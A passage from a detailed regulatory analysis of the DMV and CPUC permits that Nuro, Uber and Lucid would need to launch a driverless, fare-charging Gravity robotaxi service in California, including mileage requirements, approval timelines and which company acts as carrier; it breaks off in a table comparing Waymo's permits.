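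Uber's plan to own the fleet adds to Nuro's duties. The DMV uses "end user" for a registered owner or lessee that is not the manufacturer. That wording would cover Uber, though the DMV probably had private buyers in mind. Nuro would have to give the DMV a plan for educating Uber about the ODD, how to engage and disengage the driving system, and what happens when a sensor is damaged. Nuro would also have to prevent each car from driving itself until the latest validated updates were installed.

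The current test cars may be hard to move into Uber's fleet. The California DMV's testing rules restrict the transfer of cars that a company has tested on public roads. The company can sell them to another holder of a testing permit, but Uber does not have one. Most of the other exceptions involve scrapping the car, giving it to a museum or research institution, or removing its self-driving capability. Another exception covers a manufacturer that builds a vehicle and then equips it with autonomous technology, but it is unclear whether this applies to a car built by Lucid and equipped by Nuro. The restriction would not matter if Uber already owned the cars or if Nuro kept them.

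### The April 2026 rules

The DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, a summary by a testing and certification company, gives the same day as the effective date. Some requirements started later. Police could send companies notices of traffic violations from 1 July, and the new monthly testing reports became mandatory on 26 August, 120 days after the effective date. Inside Global Tech noted that the CPUC's requirements did not change.

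A company that wants to deploy a driverless car of ordinary weight now goes through three steps:

1. It tests with a safety driver for at least 50,000 autonomous miles, then applies for a driverless testing permit.
2. It tests without a safety driver for at least another 50,000 miles.
3. It applies for deployment, with a description of its safety case and data from its tests.

To meet the second requirement, a car that needs no driver must cover 50,000 miles under the driverless testing permit. The rule can seem to offer a choice because it calls for the miles under the permit for testing with a driver "or" under the driverless permit, but each half of the sentence applies to a different kind of vehicle. The California DMV's announcement supports this reading, since it describes 50,000 miles "at each phase". So does *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous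 Vehicles* (2026), an account of the rules by the law firm Sidley.

Vehicles with a top speed of 25 mph need only 10,000 miles at each stage, while heavy trucks need 500,000. These are minimums, and the DMV can ask for more information. It approves an application only if it concludes from the company's testing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk.

### What goes into the safety case

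The applicant must describe evidence in five areas: functional safety, safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity, and operational safety. In engineering, functional safety concerns failures, such as a brake controller losing power. Safety of the intended function concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. Artificial intelligence safety covers risks specific to machine learning.

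The description must also address 14 topics, or explain why one does not apply. Under "vehicle integration", Nuro might describe the changes to the original Gravity and their effect on its existing safety features. It would need Lucid's help, because the two companies' systems work together to brake the car. For remote assistance, Nuro must give the average and maximum delay in the connection between the car and its support staff, and explain how it tested that the service still works with those delays. Other topics include expected fleet size, maintenance, and how the car responds when passengers misuse it.

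The DMV does not require all the evidence underlying a safety case. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the changes it made while drafting the rules, describes that evidence as potentially "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV also accepts that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so each company must explain which standards and methods it used. This gives companies considerable freedom but makes their safety cases difficult to compare.

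The DMV may, but need not, bring in outside experts to review the case, under contracts that require them to protect confidential information. The rules do not require the DMV to publish the experts' findings.

The DMV dropped a proposal to require companies to send it a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. Commenters had complained that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be a burden. Companies now submit a description with certain applications, or when the DMV asks for one. The DMV may therefore not see a safety case for the Gravity's newer hardware and software until Nuro applies for deployment.

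### System failures instead of disengagements

The new monthly reports of system failures replace annual reports of disengagements. The California DMV concluded that disengagement counts gave no meaningful insight into safety. The industry had also opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting.

The old figures could make a company that told its drivers to take over early look worse than one that let its cars carry on. The new measure depends more on the company's judgement, because only malfunctions count. Suppose a safety driver brakes because a Gravity is about to turn across a cyclist's path. If a sensor has failed, Nuro must report it. If every component worked but the software made a poor decision, Nuro has to decide whether that was a malfunction. But the rules don't let a company leave out a failure just because a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed.

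Failure reports matter less once a car has no driver. A first application to deploy a driverless car must include its autonomous mileage and the past year's immobilizations, hard-braking events and collision reports to the federal regulator. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second, about 7 mph, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Companies report it only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so an emergency stop on a 25 mph residential street would not appear in the application.

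### Which miles count

Only makers of heavy trucks can count miles driven in other states, and only for up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles they need at each stage. The Gravity's tests in Houston therefore do not count toward Nuro's California total. The closed-course tests in Las Vegas do not count either, because the miles must be driven on public roads.

The driverless total should include driverless tests with an engineer in the back and free rides for employees, but not trips with a safety driver.

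The miles must also cover the whole intended ODD. Fifty thousand miles driven only in Palo Alto and Mountain View would not be enough for a service across Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, although the rules set no minimum for each city. Nuro could apply to deploy in a smaller area first.

It is less clear whether miles in another vehicle count. The rule refers to miles that "the manufacturer" has tested, without requiring a particular model, so Nuro could argue that miles driven by its R3 delivery robots count. But Nuro would be unwise to rely on them, because the rest of the rules suggest they don't. A company that adds a model to its deployment permit must complete another 25,000 miles, which would make little sense if it could reuse miles from the old model. The R3 also has a different body and different brakes, and carries no passengers.

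### How long 50,000 miles takes

The number of days needed is the required mileage divided by the fleet's total daily mileage. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day cover 2,000 miles a day, so they reach 50,000 miles in 25 days. The table shows the results for different fleet sizes and daily distances, rounded up to whole days, and includes the 25,000 miles needed to amend an existing permit.

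| Cars in use every day | Miles per car per day | Days to 25,000 miles | Days to 50,000 miles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 13 | 25 |
| 50 | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 3 | 5 |

A hundred miles a day is a reasonable figure for a working test car, since it takes a little under seven hours at an average of 15 mph in city traffic. The number of cars is harder to estimate. The programme has more than 100 Gravitys, but the number running without a safety driver is not known, and a cautious company would start with a few.

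If the driverless tests began on 24 November, 20 cars each driving 100 miles a day would reach 50,000 miles on 19 December. At 50 miles a day each, ten cars would reach it on 4 March 2027 and five in June. The mileage requirement could therefore delay the launch if Nuro expands the driverless fleet slowly.

The calculation leaves out days when heavy rain keeps the cars off the road, time spent fixing faults and preparing the application, and the DMV's review. The department has 30 business days to decide whether an application is complete and, once it is complete, another 30 to send back any corrections. It has no deadline for the final decision.

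If Nuro filed a complete application on 21 December, the DMV could take until early February to confirm that it was complete and until the second half of March to ask for corrections. The DMV could move faster, but it cannot approve a driverless vehicle until 30 days after giving public notice.

### The steering wheel and pedals

Every applicant must certify that its vehicles meet federal motor vehicle safety standards or show that the federal regulator has granted an exemption. The Gravity has an advantage because it keeps its steering wheel and pedals, and Lucid already sells the model to ordinary drivers. Zoox needed a federal exemption for a vehicle designed without those controls.

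Nuro must still certify that its technology does not disable any safety feature that federal standards require. The Gravity keeps its steering wheel and pedals and most likely needs no exemption, but adding sensors, computers and new connections to the brakes could affect its compliance.

The controls also let Nuro put a safety driver back in the car when it needs one, and let someone drive a stranded Gravity out of a traffic lane.

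### Does Nuro need only an amendment?

Nuro received California's first DMV deployment permit in 2020. The Hill's *California grants first permit for commercial use of self-driving cars to Nuro* said it covered driverless delivery cars near the company's headquarters. If the permit is still valid, Nuro might be able to add the Gravity to it instead of applying for a new one.

The permit appears to be valid. The California DMV still listed it on 5 November 2026, and under the current rules a deployment permit lasts until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. The rules contain no transition clause requiring existing holders to reapply. Nuro's decision to end its delivery programme did not cancel the permit, but the company must keep its insurance and the information it gave the DMV up to date.

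The argument that the permit already covers the Gravity is much weaker. Robotics and Automation News (2021) reported that Nuro would begin its service with self-driving Toyota Priuses and then add the R2 delivery robot, so the permit was never limited to small robots. But the Gravity is a different make and model from the Prius, and the current rules require an amendment to add one. Nuro cannot deploy the new vehicle until the DMV approves the amendment.

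The change of vehicle requires a permit amendment. A new version of the driving system does not require one by itself. Neither does raising the Gravity's top speed to 45 mph, because the permit already allows 35 mph and only an increase of more than 15 mph triggers the requirement.

Nuro already has a valid deployment permit, so amending it appears to be the correct procedure, even though the car and its purpose are new. Under the California DMV's rules, an "original" application comes from a manufacturer that has no valid deployment permit, while a manufacturer that has one applies to amend it.

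An amendment could save Nuro a lot of testing, because it requires 25,000 miles instead of 50,000. The company can drive them under either testing permit, so it could in principle qualify using only miles with a safety driver. It has probably driven that far already, since it began supervised autonomous tests in the Bay Area a year ago and now has more than 100 cars. An amendment also doesn't require the operating data that a first application must include, though the DMV can ask for it.

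The other requirements are much the same. Nuro would need an updated safety case, which it could support with data from road tests or simulation. It would have to notify local authorities, supply a plan for emergency crews and show how passengers can talk to support staff. The fee is $3,275 for either kind of application, and the same review periods and public notice apply.

According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles, the DMV required Nuro in 2020 to certify that it had tested its delivery vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe. Nuro would have to make a similar certification for the Gravity rather than rely on the earlier one.

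The amendment rule does not fit easily with the process described in the DMV's announcement, in which companies progress to driverless testing before they apply for commercial deployment. Read literally, the rule would let Nuro deploy a new passenger car that had never driven with an empty driver's seat. The DMV could prevent that by asking for driverless data or by finding the safety case inadequate. Nuro can probably use an amendment, but the DMV seems unlikely to approve one without substantial evidence from the tests that began in November.

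### Whether Nuro has applied

There is no known application to deploy the Gravity. Nuro had not applied when Electrek reported on the project in May. It could have applied since, because the DMV lists only the permits it has granted, not pending applications. The November start of driverless testing does not rule this out, because the miles needed for an amendment can come from supervised tests.

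The public notice should be a clearer sign. To approve the Gravity by 31 March 2027, the last day of the partners' launch window, the DMV would have to give notice by 1 March. For a paid launch within that window, the notice would have to come earlier, to leave time for the CPUC's approval.

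## Charging a fare: the CPUC Driverless Deployment permit

Even with a DMV deployment permit for the Gravity, Nuro could not charge fares without CPUC approval. The commission's rules on fares come from decision D.20-11-046 of 19 November 2020. San Francisco's two transport agencies asked for a rehearing the next month. The CPUC's *Order Modifying Certain Holdings of Decision 20-11-046 and Denying Rehearing* (2021) amended parts of the decision but kept both new fare-charging programmes.

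### Two permits that allow fares

Both the Drivered Deployment and Driverless Deployment permits let strangers share a car and split the fare. Each requires 30 days of driving on California roads after the DMV grants its own deployment permit.

CPUC staff can issue a Drivered Deployment permit, but only the commissioners can approve a driverless one. In 2020 the industry, its trade associations and some academics wanted staff to decide instead, objecting that a vote would be politicised and take more than ten months. The CPUC conceded that delays happen but kept the vote because it gives other parties notice and a chance to be heard as a service moves from pilot to deployment.

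### Can Nuro skip the pilot or file early?

A company does not need a Driverless Pilot permit before it applies for Driverless Deployment. The CPUC decision opens the programme to any charter-party carrier with a DMV deployment permit, and does not mention a pilot. The staff's application guide, CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Drivered and Driverless Pilot and Phase I Deployment Programs* (2024), supports this reading, because it tells applicants without a carrier licence to apply for one alongside their driverless application. If they needed a pilot permit first, they would already have a carrier licence.

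The CPUC's announcement on the day of the decision differs from it, describing eligible companies as those with a charter-party permit or certificate "in the Drivered AV Passenger Service Pilot Program" (CPUC, 2020). The decision is binding, and Nuro is in the Drivered Pilot anyway, so the discrepancy does not affect Nuro.

A company must attach its DMV permit to its CPUC application, so it cannot apply before the DMV has issued one. In 2020, an industry group, the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, asked the CPUC to accept applications while the DMV permit was still pending. The CPUC refused because it relies on that permit to show that the vehicle is safe.

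Nuro can therefore skip the pilot, but it cannot save time by having the two agencies review its applications at the same time. It can draft its CPUC documents while it waits for the DMV. CPUC staff will answer procedural questions about a draft, but they give no feedback on its substance until the company files.

### The application, in order

**Carrier licence.** Nuro already has this licence, a CPUC Class P charter-party permit for vehicles with fewer than 16 seats. One licence can cover several self-driving programmes, so Nuro would send only the documents specific to the new programme and pay no further filing fee. If a company has no licence, staff can review its licence application at the same time as the rest of its application.

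The **DMV deployment permit** must cover the vehicles that will carry passengers. Once it does, the applicant must operate a representative car for at least 30 days in the operational design domain (ODD) where it intends to offer the service. For the CPUC Driverless Deployment permit, the car must operate without a driver during this period but does not have to carry passengers.

The 30 days most likely start when the DMV approves the Gravity. Under the CPUC guide, they run from the grant of the "relevant" permit, and the DMV must have authorised each vehicle. Nuro might argue that it has already met the 30-day rule, but the guide makes that argument weak. Its basis would be that, under the decision, the days run from the company's "receipt" of a DMV deployment permit, and Nuro received one in 2020.

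The applicant submits a **statement and map of the ODD**, showing the limits it certified to the DMV. The commission publishes them, so Nuro's application should finally show whether the Gravity may use freeways.

**Passenger safety plan.** In the Driverless Pilot, staff receive this plan for information only. In Driverless Deployment, it is open to protest and is part of what the commissioners vote on. It must explain how the company will:

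- reduce the risks of riding without a driver
- prevent and respond to assault and harassment in shared rides, if it offers them
- respond to dangers such as hostile people
- teach passengers about the technology and safety procedures
- help customers find the right car, get in and get out safely
- let passengers reach support staff and get a prompt, complete answer
- handle and keep comments and complaints
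- make all these measures work for disabled passengers

The plan deals only with passengers. Los Angeles's transport department wanted it to cover the safety of all road users, but the CPUC left the question of how well the car drives to the DMV.

The staff guide suggests situations that a plan might cover. A passenger having a heart attack may be unable to press a help button, so the company should explain how it would notice and what it would do. A passenger whose phone has died needs another way to call for help. If a Gravity stops in a traffic lane, Nuro has to get its passengers out without sending them into the path of other cars. The company should also explain how fleet growth will affect staffing and response times, which matters for a partnership that plans to add tens of thousands of vehicles.

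Nuro would need Uber's help with the plan because riders will book through Uber's app. Nuro could save some work by leaving out shared rides, but adding them later would require another vote by the commissioners.

**Tier 3 advice letter.** The advice letter is the application. It contains the documents above, a data reporting plan and an explanation of how the company will comply with the general rules for charter-party carriers. Nuro would email it to the commission's staff and to everyone on the service lists for the commission's proceedings on self-driving cars and ride-hailing, so outsiders would learn of an application almost immediately.

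**Protests and replies.** Anyone can protest or comment within 20 days. The applicant must answer protests within five business days after that period ends. Staff can ask for more information at any stage, and the applicant normally has five business days to provide it.

CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists the limited grounds for protest under the commission's rules, including improper notice, conflict with the law or a commission order, and material errors or omissions. Objecting to the commission's settled policy is not a valid ground, so a taxi association could not block Nuro by arguing that robotaxis will put drivers out of work. It would have a better chance if it showed that Nuro's safety plan had no procedure for helping a wheelchair user out of a stranded car.

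**Draft resolution and vote.** Staff have an initial 30 days to review the letter. They can then extend the review for up to 300 days, which is called "suspending" the letter. When they finish, they publish a draft resolution recommending approval or rejection. The public has 20 days to comment, and the commissioners cannot vote until 30 days after the draft appears.

### The shortest possible calendar

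The table assumes that Nuro starts its 30 days of driving as soon as the DMV approves the Gravity, and that neither Nuro nor the staff loses a day.

| Step | Minimum time | Days since DMV approval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drive a representative car in the intended ODD | 30 days | 30 |
| File the advice letter and wait for protests | 20 days | 50 |
| Reply to any protests | None; up to five business days allowed | 50 |
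| Staff publish a draft resolution | None | 50 |
| Wait for the commissioners' vote | 30 days | 80 |

The DMV would have to approve the Gravity by 8 January 2027 for the CPUC to vote by 31 March, the last day of the partners' launch window. The DMV must give 30 days' public notice first, so the notice would have to appear by 9 December 2026. No such notice was known as of 5 December.

If staff agreed that Nuro's 2020 permit had already started the 30-day period, the minimum would fall to 50 days. The DMV could then approve the car as late as 9 February.

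Both dates are theoretical because they require staff to write the draft resolution on the day the protest period closes and the commissioners to be meeting on the right day. After filing their letters, Cruise waited about seven months for its first driverless approval and Waymo about eight. If the DMV approved the Gravity on 8 January and approval of Nuro's letter took seven months, paid driverless rides would begin in September 2027. A paid driverless launch in the first quarter is therefore very unlikely.

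### Whether Nuro or Uber has filed

As of its 25 February 2026 update, the CPUC page that tracks these advice letters listed two from Cruise, four from Waymo and none from Nuro or Uber. Nuro received its Drivered Pilot permit more than two months after that update, so Nuro or Uber may have filed one since.

The DMV's list of 5 November is better evidence because it includes no deployment approval that appears to cover the Gravity. Without one, Nuro could not have filed a complete letter by then. If the DMV approved the car after that date, Nuro would still have been completing its 30 days of driving in early December, unless staff counted the 30 days from the 2020 permit.

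### Other lawful ways to open

The partners could still open a service to the public in the first quarter, but they would have to either make rides free or keep a safety driver in the car.

| Type of service | Empty driver's seat? | Fares? | DMV deployment approval needed? | Who decides at the CPUC? | By 31 March 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless Pilot | Yes | No | No | Staff | Realistic |
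| Drivered Deployment | No | Yes | Yes | Staff | Possible, but tight |
| Driverless Deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Commissioners | Very unlikely |

Free driverless rides are the easiest to arrange, because Nuro appears to need only one more permit for them, the Driverless Pilot permit. Uber would pay for every trip.

Before Nuro can charge for rides with a safety driver, the DMV must approve the Gravity for deployment. Nuro would then drive for 30 days and ask CPUC staff to convert its Drivered Pilot permit, which requires no advice letter or vote. The rules set no minimum time for the staff's review. The commission's 2018 guide gives an estimate of three to six weeks for pilot applications. If this review took as long, the DMV would have to approve the car by early February (for a three-week review) or mid-January (for a six-week review) for the service to start by 31 March.

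Conversion has two drawbacks. The new permit would replace Nuro's Drivered Pilot permit. Nuro would also lose its exemption for manufacturer's plates and have to register the Gravitys commercially before charging for rides.

Nuro could combine the two approaches, because one carrier licence can cover several programmes and conversion would not end a Driverless Pilot permit. Uber could then offer free driverless rides and paid rides with a safety driver on the same day.

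The partners have announced a driverless service that charges the public, and neither option would provide that, even if they did both. Free driverless rides would come closer, because only the price would be different for the passenger. Uber could accurately call that a public launch, but not a commercial one. Paid rides with a safety driver would bring in revenue, but they would not be driverless, which is the main difference between the service and an ordinary Uber trip.

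### What changes after approval

A carrier with a Driverless Deployment permit must file a Tier 2 advice letter before making a change that would materially affect its passenger safety plan. Under the CPUC guide, any change to the ODD counts as material. Staff can normally approve these letters without a vote, because they only have to check that the new plan meets rules the commission has already set.

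If the Gravity service began with approval for all of Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, Uber could extend it from Palo Alto to San Jose without an advice letter, though staff encourage carriers to tell them about such changes. To add San Francisco, Nuro would need the DMV's approval and then a Tier 2 letter, but not another 30 days of driving.

Waymo's fourth letter shows how the procedure works. In November 2025 the DMV approved a larger area for Waymo in Northern and Southern California and a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo filed an updated safety plan in January 2026. San Diego's public transport agency and its taxicab advisory committee protested, arguing that the cars could block trolley tracks, that taxi drivers would lose work, and that local governments should have a say.

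The CPUC said that the arguments about taxis and local control challenged policy it had already settled, and that the DMV was responsible for the safety of the cars on the road. But its staff asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and about protecting passengers during major disruptions. They approved the letter in August, and Waymo could begin charging for rides in the new areas the same day.

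The commission's proposed decision of September 2026 would require a carrier in Driverless Deployment to file a Tier 2 advice letter for each new "vehicle platform", with proof of the DMV's approval, an updated safety plan and an updated plan for informing passengers and getting their consent. A carrier in the Driverless Pilot would instead send the same documents to staff and wait for written approval.

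The proposal would not add a step to Nuro's first application, which would already cover the Gravity, but it would matter if Uber later added another model. A second Lucid model would almost certainly count as a new platform. It is less clear whether a Gravity with new sensors would, because the CPUC does not define "platform" in the proposal.

Carriers must also report data to the commission every quarter. The CPUC's 2020 decision required mileage and passenger counts like those in the pilots, plus the time and census tract of each trip request and whether the company fulfilled it. It also required data on complaints, safety incidents, payouts and the use of electric chargers. The commission has since changed its reporting requirements, so the current list may differ.

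The 2020 decision addresses accessibility mainly through reporting. Local governments wanted each applicant to submit detailed plans for equity, accessibility and climate protection, but the commission said such plans might be speculative in a young industry. It instead required carriers to describe their work with disabled people and report how many requests for wheelchair-accessible rides they received, met and could not meet. Nuro would have to count a request as unfulfilled if a wheelchair user asked for an accessible Gravity and none was available.

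The Driverless Pilot's rules on passenger consent and on recording conversations with remote staff continue in much the same form.

No one under 18 may ride without an adult, even if an adult booked the trip, so a parent could not use Uber to send a 16-year-old home alone in a Gravity. In 2020, Waymo asked the commission to require only that an adult make the booking, but the commission called that a loophole. The commission plans to address unaccompanied minors again in a separate decision.

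## Which company is the carrier when three share the service

The CPUC designed its self-driving permits for companies that own and run their fleets and hold the DMV permit themselves. The CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking*, a draft of the order that opened the commission's current review in August 2025, describes every permit holder at that time as a company of this kind. The Gravity partners have split those jobs among three companies, so it is less clear which company needs which permit.

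### Manufacturer, charter-party carrier and TNC

The DMV treats Nuro as the Gravity's manufacturer because a company that installs self-driving technology in another company's car counts as one. Section 38750 of the Vehicle Code also covers a company that builds a car and installs the technology itself, so Lucid might qualify if it fitted Nuro's sensors and computers on its own assembly line.

Nuro has been a charter-party carrier since May 2026, when the CPUC admitted it to the Drivered Pilot. The legal definition covers anyone who carries people by road for compensation, whether under private contracts or for the general public. Uber might also meet that definition in the planned service, because it would own the cars and collect the fares.

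Under section 5431 of the Public Utilities Code, a transportation network company (TNC) uses an app to "connect passengers with drivers using a personal vehicle". The driver must own the vehicle, lease it, rent it for up to 30 days or otherwise have permission to use it. Uber is a TNC. In *Advice Letter No. 37* (2025), Uber asked to deduct its spending on wheelchair-accessible vehicles from a fee that TNCs pay into a state accessibility fund.

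Lucid has none of the three roles. The CPUC listed 12 companies to answer its questions about self-driving passenger service, including Nuro and Uber but not Lucid.

The companies' descriptions make it less clear that Nuro is the carrier. Nuro said in May that it operates the test fleet, but it says on its partnership page that Uber "will own and operate the vehicles" with outside fleet partners. "Operate" could mean charging, cleaning and repairing the cars, which a contractor can do for a carrier. If it means running the passenger service, Uber looks more like the carrier.

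### Does Uber's existing licence cover the Gravity?

Uber already sells millions of rides, so it is natural to think that it needs no new licence to sell these. The argument runs like this:

1. Uber has a TNC licence.
2. A TNC licence allows a company to sell rides through an app.
3. A trip in a Gravity is a ride sold through an app.
4. Uber therefore needs no further permission to offer trips in a Gravity.

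The second premise is too broad. A TNC licence covers rides in which the app connects a passenger with a driver who is using a personal vehicle, as in an ordinary Uber trip. A ride in a driverless Gravity does not fit that description, because there is no driver for the app to connect the passenger with.

The argument is stronger for a Gravity with a safety driver, because someone with permission to use the car is in it, so the trip arguably fits the wording of the TNC definition. But the CPUC authorises passenger service in self-driving cars through charter-party permits, and a company can get one only if it holds the matching DMV permit, which Uber does not.

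Uber may still be right that it needs no new permit if it only takes bookings and Nuro is the carrier. The conditions of Nuro's pilot permit do not forbid Nuro to take bookings through another company's app. The CPUC says it has no specific rules on one company dispatching another's self-driving cars, so it has neither approved nor banned the practice.

The commission's draft order mentions Uber Black, Uber's service with professional drivers, as a possible model. In Uber Black, a "prime" carrier takes the booking and passes it to a "subcarrier", which provides the ride. Both are charter-party carriers. If the commission required the same arrangement for the Gravity, Uber's TNC licence would not be enough even to take bookings. The commission thinks similar models "may be reasonable" for self-driving cars, but says it would first have to clarify the rules on data, accountability and safety.

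### Can Nuro carry passengers in Uber's cars?

General Order 157-E is the CPUC's rulebook for charter-party carriers. Part 4.01 requires each carrier to give the commission a list of the vehicles it uses, and it can list only vehicles that it owns or leases. Nuro may not use a car that isn't on its list, and it has ten days to report each car it puts into or takes out of service.

This does not appear to be a problem for the test cars. Nuro presumably owns or leases those cars, since its exemption from Part 4.01 concerns their manufacturer's plates and does not mention ownership. The problem would begin when Uber's own fleet started carrying passengers, because Nuro would then be the carrier for cars its customer owns. The partners have three main ways to deal with this.

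The simplest option is for Uber to buy the cars and lease them to Nuro, which would add them to its list. This satisfies Part 4.01 as written, so it needs no exemption or vote. Uber could still charge, clean and repair the cars under contract, and outside fleet partners could also lease their cars to Nuro. But Nuro, which wants to license its software, would have to lease every Gravity in the California service. CPUC staff might also object if Nuro leased the cars only on paper and Uber decided when and where they ran.

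Nuro could instead ask for an exemption. In the pilots, staff can grant one for up to 12 months and renew it once for another 12. The carrier has to show that the exemption fits the pilot's purpose and that its operations would be "functionally equivalent" to what the general order requires. For a service that charges fares, an ownership exemption needs an order from the commission itself.

Staff can convert Nuro's Drivered Pilot permit into a Drivered Deployment permit without a vote. But if Uber owned the cars and did not lease them to Nuro, the commissioners would still have to approve the exemption, which would remove much of the advantage of charging for rides with a safety driver. For a driverless service, Nuro could request the exemption in its Tier 3 advice letter, which needs a vote anyway.

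The CPUC has let self-driving carriers use cars they neither own nor lease, but only when the carrier's parent company owned them. Uber has invested in Nuro but is not its parent. Nuro could argue that the same principle applies because it would remain responsible for every car. But a parent company controls its subsidiary, while Uber and Nuro are separate businesses with a contract. If they disagreed about the cost of repairs, Uber might have reason to delay work that Nuro thought necessary. Nuro would probably need to show that its contract lets it take any car out of service.

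The commission's proposed decision of September 2026 would make the parent-company exemption easier to get. Staff could grant it for fare-charging services as well as pilots, and it would last as long as the carrier kept its permit and the relevant facts did not change. The commission reasons that nobody has contested these exemptions and that it has seen no related safety problems. Waymo and Volkswagen wanted staff to have this power.

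The proposal would not help Nuro with Uber's cars, because it covers only "vehicles owned by the carrier's parent company". Other exemptions would still go through the existing process. The commission's summary of comments on this subject includes comments from Waymo, Zoox and Volkswagen but not from Nuro or Uber, so there is no sign that either asked for a broader exemption.

The third possibility is for Uber to become the carrier. It could then list its own cars, but it would need a DMV manufacturer's permit to enter the CPUC's self-driving programmes. To qualify, it would have to equip the cars with the technology itself, or persuade the commission to let a carrier rely on another company's DMV permit. Uber also could not use Nuro's CPUC permit on its own initiative, because Nuro may not sell, assign or lease it without the commission's authorisation.

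A lease is the most likely choice. It requires no change to the rules and leaves Nuro with both the DMV permit and the carrier's licence.

### Who answers after a crash or a complaint

The table assumes that Nuro remains both manufacturer and carrier, and that the Gravity service has all the permits it needs.

| What happens | Who answers, and to which agency | How another partner may be involved |
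|---|---|---|
| A driverless Gravity misjudges a gap and hits a parked car | Nuro, to the DMV | Uber may hold the car's repair records |
| The brakes fail because of a manufacturing defect | Lucid, to the federal road safety regulator; Nuro, to the DMV | Uber may have to take its cars off the road |
| Police see a Gravity make an illegal turn | Nuro, to the DMV | Uber's app may have chosen the destination entrance |
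| A Gravity lets a passenger out too far from the kerb | Nuro, to the CPUC, if the stop breaks a local ordinance | Uber's app may have suggested the spot |
| Support staff ignore a passenger's call for help | Nuro, to the CPUC | Uber may employ the staff |
| A human Uber driver threatens a passenger on an ordinary trip | Uber, to the CPUC | None |

California lets cities prohibit commercial vehicles from loading or unloading passengers more than 18 inches from the kerb, and Nuro's pilot permit requires the company to comply with such ordinances.

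Neither agency decides who pays for an injury. The injured person could sue any of the three companies, and the contracts between them would probably determine how they shared the cost.

If the DMV suspended Nuro's permit, Nuro's CPUC authority would automatically be suspended too, and the Gravity service would stop. Uber's app could still offer the same passengers a human driver the same day, because Uber's TNC licence is separate.

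The CPUC would still have some power to investigate Uber's part in the service. Section 425 of the Public Utilities Code lets the commission's staff inspect the books of carriers and certain related businesses. Where the commission thinks it necessary, this power extends to anyone who controls or is affiliated with a carrier. Uber might count as an affiliate because of its investment in Nuro, depending on how the commission read the term.

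### What the CPUC is asking about partnerships

When it opened rulemaking R.25-08-013, the CPUC (2025) included partnerships between self-driving operators and other licensed carriers in its scope. The draft order asks four questions about them:

- Should an operator's passenger safety plan cover any extra risks of working through another company's platform?
- Should the plan include more emergency measures if passengers rely on the partner's customer support and complaint system?
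- Should a partner that sends trip requests to a self-driving operator have to report the data required of self-driving carriers?
- What other requirements, if any, should apply to the partner before or during the service?

At the first hearing, in January 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker said the rulemaking would produce a framework for "novel business structures", according to the transcript, CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). Representatives of Uber, Lyft, Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, but not Nuro, introduced themselves at the start, along with San Francisco's city attorney, the SEIU service workers' union and the city's taxi workers.

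No proposed answer to the four questions is known. The commission's September proposal deals with other subjects, and its summary of comments does not record what anyone said about partnerships. Newsio (2025) reported that the public argument among Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and Uber was mainly about driver-assistance systems that need an attentive human. Uber's and Nuro's positions on partnerships are therefore unclear. The other parties' comments on related subjects only suggest which arguments they might make about partnerships.

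Waymo, Zoox, Lyft and Tesla opposed new reports on airport trips because existing reports cover those trips. This is also a good argument against making Uber report on the Gravity, because if Nuro reports every trip, a second report from Uber would add work but little information.

The argument fails for trips that never take place, because carriers must also report the requests they could not meet. If Uber's app finds no wheelchair-accessible Gravity for someone in San Jose, Uber knows about the request, but Nuro may not. Either Uber has to report the request to the commission, or Nuro needs a contract that requires Uber to share the data.

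Cities are more concerned about emergencies. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a power cut on 20 December 2025, when emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. The agency wants the state to require emergency plans from permit holders, with more duties for larger fleets.

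If that proposal applied to the Gravity, the size of Nuro's duty would depend largely on Uber, which will buy the cars. Nuro would also have to ensure that enough people were available to answer the hotline and retrieve stranded vehicles, even if those people worked for Uber or a fleet partner. This is a strong reason to place some requirements directly on the partner.

SEIU has filed a formal complaint against Waymo. According to the CPUC, the union alleges that Waymo has caused competitive harm to members who drive for TNCs. It wants financial penalties, more requirements for Waymo's driverless service and the suspension of Waymo's permit. A similar complaint about the Gravity would probably target Nuro as the permit holder, although Uber would decide through its app whether to send a passenger a robotaxi or one of the union's members. Drivers could reasonably argue that Uber should answer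 for that choice.

There is a strong case for requiring the safety plan to include more detail on customer support. Uber offers "real-time support and fleet operations" to companies that make self-driving systems, so a passenger in trouble might reach Uber's staff before Nuro's. Staff who normally deal with lost phones and disputed fares may not know how to stop a Gravity or unlock its doors. Nuro could object that it is already responsible for getting passengers a prompt and complete answer, whoever picks up, but the commission cannot judge the plan without knowing how quickly those staff can reach someone who knows what to do.

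## How Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Tesla went about it, and how long it took

As far as public records show, only Waymo and Cruise have received permission to charge for driverless rides in California. Each supplied its own software and ran its own passenger service, so neither faced the questions about each company's role that Nuro, Uber and Lucid do. The CPUC still took seven or eight months to approve each application. Zoox got its first driverless testing permit in 2020 and still doesn't charge for rides in California. Tesla charges fares in the Bay Area, but every car has a human driver, and the company has no permit for driverless service.

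### Who got which permit, and when

The table combines DMV and CPUC records with press reports. "Skipped" means that the company has reached a later stage without that permit.

| Company | DMV testing (with a driver) | DMV driverless testing | DMV deployment | CPUC Drivered Pilot | CPUC Driverless Pilot | CPUC Drivered Deployment | CPUC Driverless Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Yes | Oct 2018 | Sept 2021 with a safety driver; Nov 2022 without | July 2019 | Nov 2022 | 28 Feb 2022 | 10 Aug 2023 |
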